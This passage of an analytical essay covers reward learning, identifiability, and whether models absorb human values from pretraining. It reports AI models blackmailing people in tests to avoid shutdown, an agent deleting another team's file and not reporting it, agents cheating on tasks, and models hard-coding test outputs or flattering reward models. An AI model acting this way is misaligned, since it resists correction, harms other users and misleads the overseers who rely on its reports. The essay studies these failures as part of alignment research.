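Step 3 is an inference from this work, since Barnett was arguing with MIRI, and Marks and colleagues were explaining how assistants behave. Arb Research comes close to stating it in a list of assumptions behind the labs' usual approach to alignment. The list includes the assumptions that models learn "a fundamentally humanish ontology" (a humanlike way of dividing up the world) and that noise in the training data does not rule out human preferences.

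Recent experience at the laboratories gives the argument some support. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that simple interventions work very well. Earlier Claude models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike's colleagues at Anthropic added examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and the rate of blackmail fell to almost zero. Boaz Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, similarly reports from OpenAI that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but he thinks the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes.

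### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a person would give a thumbs-up. The hard part, he said, was getting the right goal into the AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Smoother bearings would be useful if the machine could work, but they are not the main obstacle. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language skills like GPT-4's to arrive so early, and that this changed some of their views about AI.

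Barnett had already agreed that understanding was never the issue, and he complained that Yudkowsky was answering a claim Barnett hadn't made. His actual claim concerned the middle problem, obtaining a usable description of what people value. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also considers whether GPT-4 merely predicts human morality without caring about it. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises well, as we would expect a person's to.

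Nate Soares of MIRI gave the reply most relevant to reward learning. He argued that a model can answer moral dilemmas as well as a person and still not identify a goal that would be safe to pursue with great power. He recalled Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers whether its objective is what people value or what people give a thumbs-up. The AI could test these hypotheses by building something that looks good to people but isn't. If people rate it highly, their ratings are evidence that the objective is what people give a thumbs-up.

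This is the problem of biased raters in another form. A well-read model has concepts of both what is good and what raters approve of, and training it to earn thumbs-ups rewards it for using the second where they differ. Knowing more about people would help it find those cases. This doesn't refute Barnett, who proposed asking the model what is good, not training it on raters' approval. But in ordinary RLHF, engineers do train the model to score well with raters, or at least with a reward model that imitates them.

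### Does human text contain the missing assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone cannot separate what people want from how they go wrong, but suggested that normative assumptions could. They compared the difficulty to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They also observed that people often agree when judging others irrational, so people must share some normative assumptions. They planned to use this in later work.

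Human text is full of judgements about which choices were mistakes. People write that they regret a purchase, that a friend drinks too much, or that a reviewer mistook length for depth. A model trained on millions of these remarks has much better evidence for distinguishing what people want from their mistakes than an observer who sees only what they buy and drink.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't escape the theorem, because writing "I regret buying it" is also behaviour. The sentence could be a sincere report, a habit or an attempt to impress. To treat it as evidence of what the writer wants, we have to assume that people's statements about their mistakes are roughly reliable. That assumption seems reasonable, and the theorem shows only that some such assumption is necessary, not that a good one is hard to find.

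Scale also changes the argument about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that a sensible account of a person is complicated because it needs so much detail about human psychology. A system that already contains this detail might need only a short extra instruction, such as "do what this person would want on reflection". But as a commenter on Barnett's essay points out, a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, so what matters is how simple the right goal is compared with the wrong ones.

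Suppose, hypothetically, that a good model needs only 50 more bits of information to specify "what people value" and 40 to specify "what raters approve of". Both are tiny compared with a description from scratch. But a standard simplicity rule halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, so raters' approval is still 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. The sign-reversal problem also remains, because the goal of doing the opposite of what people value would take only a few more bits to specify than the right one. Resolving it requires evidence or an assumption about which sign is correct.

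### When prior knowledge corrects a bias

Consider again the raters who overvalue length, so that the better reply wins 38% of comparisons instead of 73%. Suppose an ideal reasoner has read enough human text to start with the odds in the table, then sees 100 comparisons:

| Explanation | Predicted wins for the better reply | Odds before | Odds after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters want only quality and choose accordingly | 73% | 1,000 | Almost 0 |
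| Raters want both quality and length | 38% | 1 | 1 |
| Raters want only quality but are biased toward length | 38% | 20 | 20 |

The first explanation starts out far more probable, but after about 25 comparisons the second is equally probable. More comparisons never change the odds between the second and third, because both predict exactly the same choices. If the reasoner correctly infers from human text that people tend to mistake length for quality, it will keep favouring the third over the second by 20 to 1.

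Prior knowledge can therefore correct a bias that all raters share, which no amount of comparison data could do. But an ordinary reward model can't use the third explanation, because the Bradley-Terry model has no term for a bias. Engineers usually start a reward model from a pretrained language model, which may well contain the information that people overrate long answers. In this kind of training, that information mainly helps the reward model predict the raters' mistakes.

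The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues combined into ensembles had all been through pretraining, and they still shared a taste for lists.

An engineer could instead ask a language model which reply is better and tell it to ignore length. The result would depend on whose judgement the model reproduces. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, which would include ordinary errors. Yudkowsky has proposed a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Barnett regards that as an aspiration for an ideal world, not the minimum for avoiding disaster. But correcting a bias that most raters share is at least a small step towards it, because the model has to give an answer that most of them did not give.

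### The same comparisons, different values

The best evidence about what reward models inherit from pretraining comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

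More generally, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". On average, five of a Gemma-based model's ten highest-ranked answers were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any post-training.

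Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000.

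This experiment tests identifiability with finite data. According to the theorems, unlimited comparisons determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which cannot change the order of "Love" and "Freedom". Here the comparisons probably contained little information about such answers, so each reward model's ranking came from its pretraining. Step 2 of the argument from scale relies on pretraining in this way, but it assumes a single human prior, and the prior turned out to depend on which company did the pretraining. The experiment doesn't test misspecification, because without a known correct ranking of love and freedom, nobody can say which model is biased.

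The gap also doesn't seem to shrink with size. Christian and colleagues compared language models directly, using the formula behind DPO to compute the reward that would turn one into the other. They weighted the result so that words neither model would use didn't dominate it. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with the size of either model, up to 70 billion parameters for Llama and 27 billion for Gemma. This counts against the idea that larger models converge on one set of values. It doesn't show that reward models make more errors as they grow, because these were language models.

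Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring error. In their example, the raters' pooled preferences among three replies form a cycle. The best a reward model can do, even if it can tell all three replies apart, is to give them equal scores. It then predicts a 50% preference in every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

This does test misspecification, since the false assumption is that one reward function explains everybody's choices. A larger reward model would make the same error in the example, because the assumption causes it. Dong and colleagues also proved that training the representation and the score together is not guaranteed to find the best level of detail. Their experiments varied the number of dimensions in a text representation, using data that included people's rankings of jokes and sushi. They did not compare language models of different sizes, so it is still unclear how much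 this matters for a large reward model.

### Agents that cheat

A model that understands what its user wants may still do something else. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

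OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

These figures are relevant to the dispute between Barnett and MIRI, but they don't test identifiability or misspecification, because the benchmark involves no raters' choices and no inferred reward. Gemini 3.8 Flash could very probably explain why deleting another team's file is wrong, so its high rate is unlikely to come from ignorance of human values. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate shows that a developer can get a model to act on what it knows nearly all the time, at least on tasks like these. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, since the developers also trained the models differently.

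Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Good behaviour on small tasks is weaker evidence of how a model will behave on serious ones. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models fairly well aligned but thinks developers have not yet faced the hard version of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Once a model's work is too complex for that, developers will have no reliable record of right and wrong answers to train on.

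Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, also doubts that step 2 will hold indefinitely. He thinks small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character the model already had. But a developer who trained a model to run a company for years would be rewarding it for gathering money and influence, and enough such training might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. In that case, knowing which characters appear in human text would help less in predicting the agent's goals.

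### Writing the goal down

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty of inferring a goal by stating it in words. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then brings out. This approach could be particularly useful for traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off.

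Yudkowsky appears to have raised the same difficulty in the comments on Barnett's essay, arguing that everyday human values don't include concepts like corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct or stop it), so a model won't learn them as values from human text. Another commenter replied that people do write about these concepts, so a developer can at least refer to them. A constitution is one way to do this.

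Hubinger explains why a description might help training. A model in reinforcement learning isn't told what the reward is, so it is "essentially searching blindly through the prior" until something works. If documents have already taught it about a suitable character, training can reach that character more easily. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model synthetic documents about AIs that flatter reward models, then trained it to show some of the traits the documents described. It also acquired the other traits. The experiment instilled a bad character, but Hubinger hopes the same method will work for a good one. Developers could then train only the traits they can easily check.

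In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a constitution is a set of normative assumptions in plain language. An instruction not to pad answers, for example, marks raters' preference for length as a mistake, which their comparisons could never show. A constitution can do this only for mistakes its writers know about.

A model also has to interpret its constitution, which may ask for answers that are both thorough and brief without saying how much added detail justifies another paragraph. Developers may leave such trade-offs to the model or settle them with examples or ratings, which bring back the raters' biases. Two models that disagree about love and freedom after identical training could also read the same constitution differently. Even a model that understands the constitution perfectly may not follow it.

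### Rewards that a computer can check

When a program can check the work, for example by running unit tests, developers don't need a behavioural model, so they can't misspecify one. But the check may still fail to capture what the developer wants. Suppose a test runs a program on ten inputs. A correct program passes, and so does one that stores the ten expected outputs. Both earn the full reward, so the reward alone doesn't favour the correct program. Which one a model writes depends on what it was already inclined to try first and on how hard each is to find. Leike writes that Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the early models with a lot of reinforcement learning, "loves hacking test cases". A developer who sees the stored outputs will know to write a better test, which can rule out this trick. Biased ratings are harder to fix, because the people who would notice the error may share the bias.

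Checkable rewards also exist only for some kinds of work. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, although his team focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't know why, but suspects that the fuzzy tasks his team had labels for don't benefit much from step-by-step reasoning. For some of this work, he suggests writing a rubric, training a model against it, and revising the rubric until the model can no longer easily exploit it.

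A reader who commented on Leike's post was less hopeful. Models can currently learn from human writing what a clear graph or a well-organised program looks like. The reader argued that as models move beyond what people can do, such examples will offer less guidance and preference data will have more influence on how models handle fuzzy judgements. If so, developers will rely more on raters' choices for the work that raters find hardest to judge.
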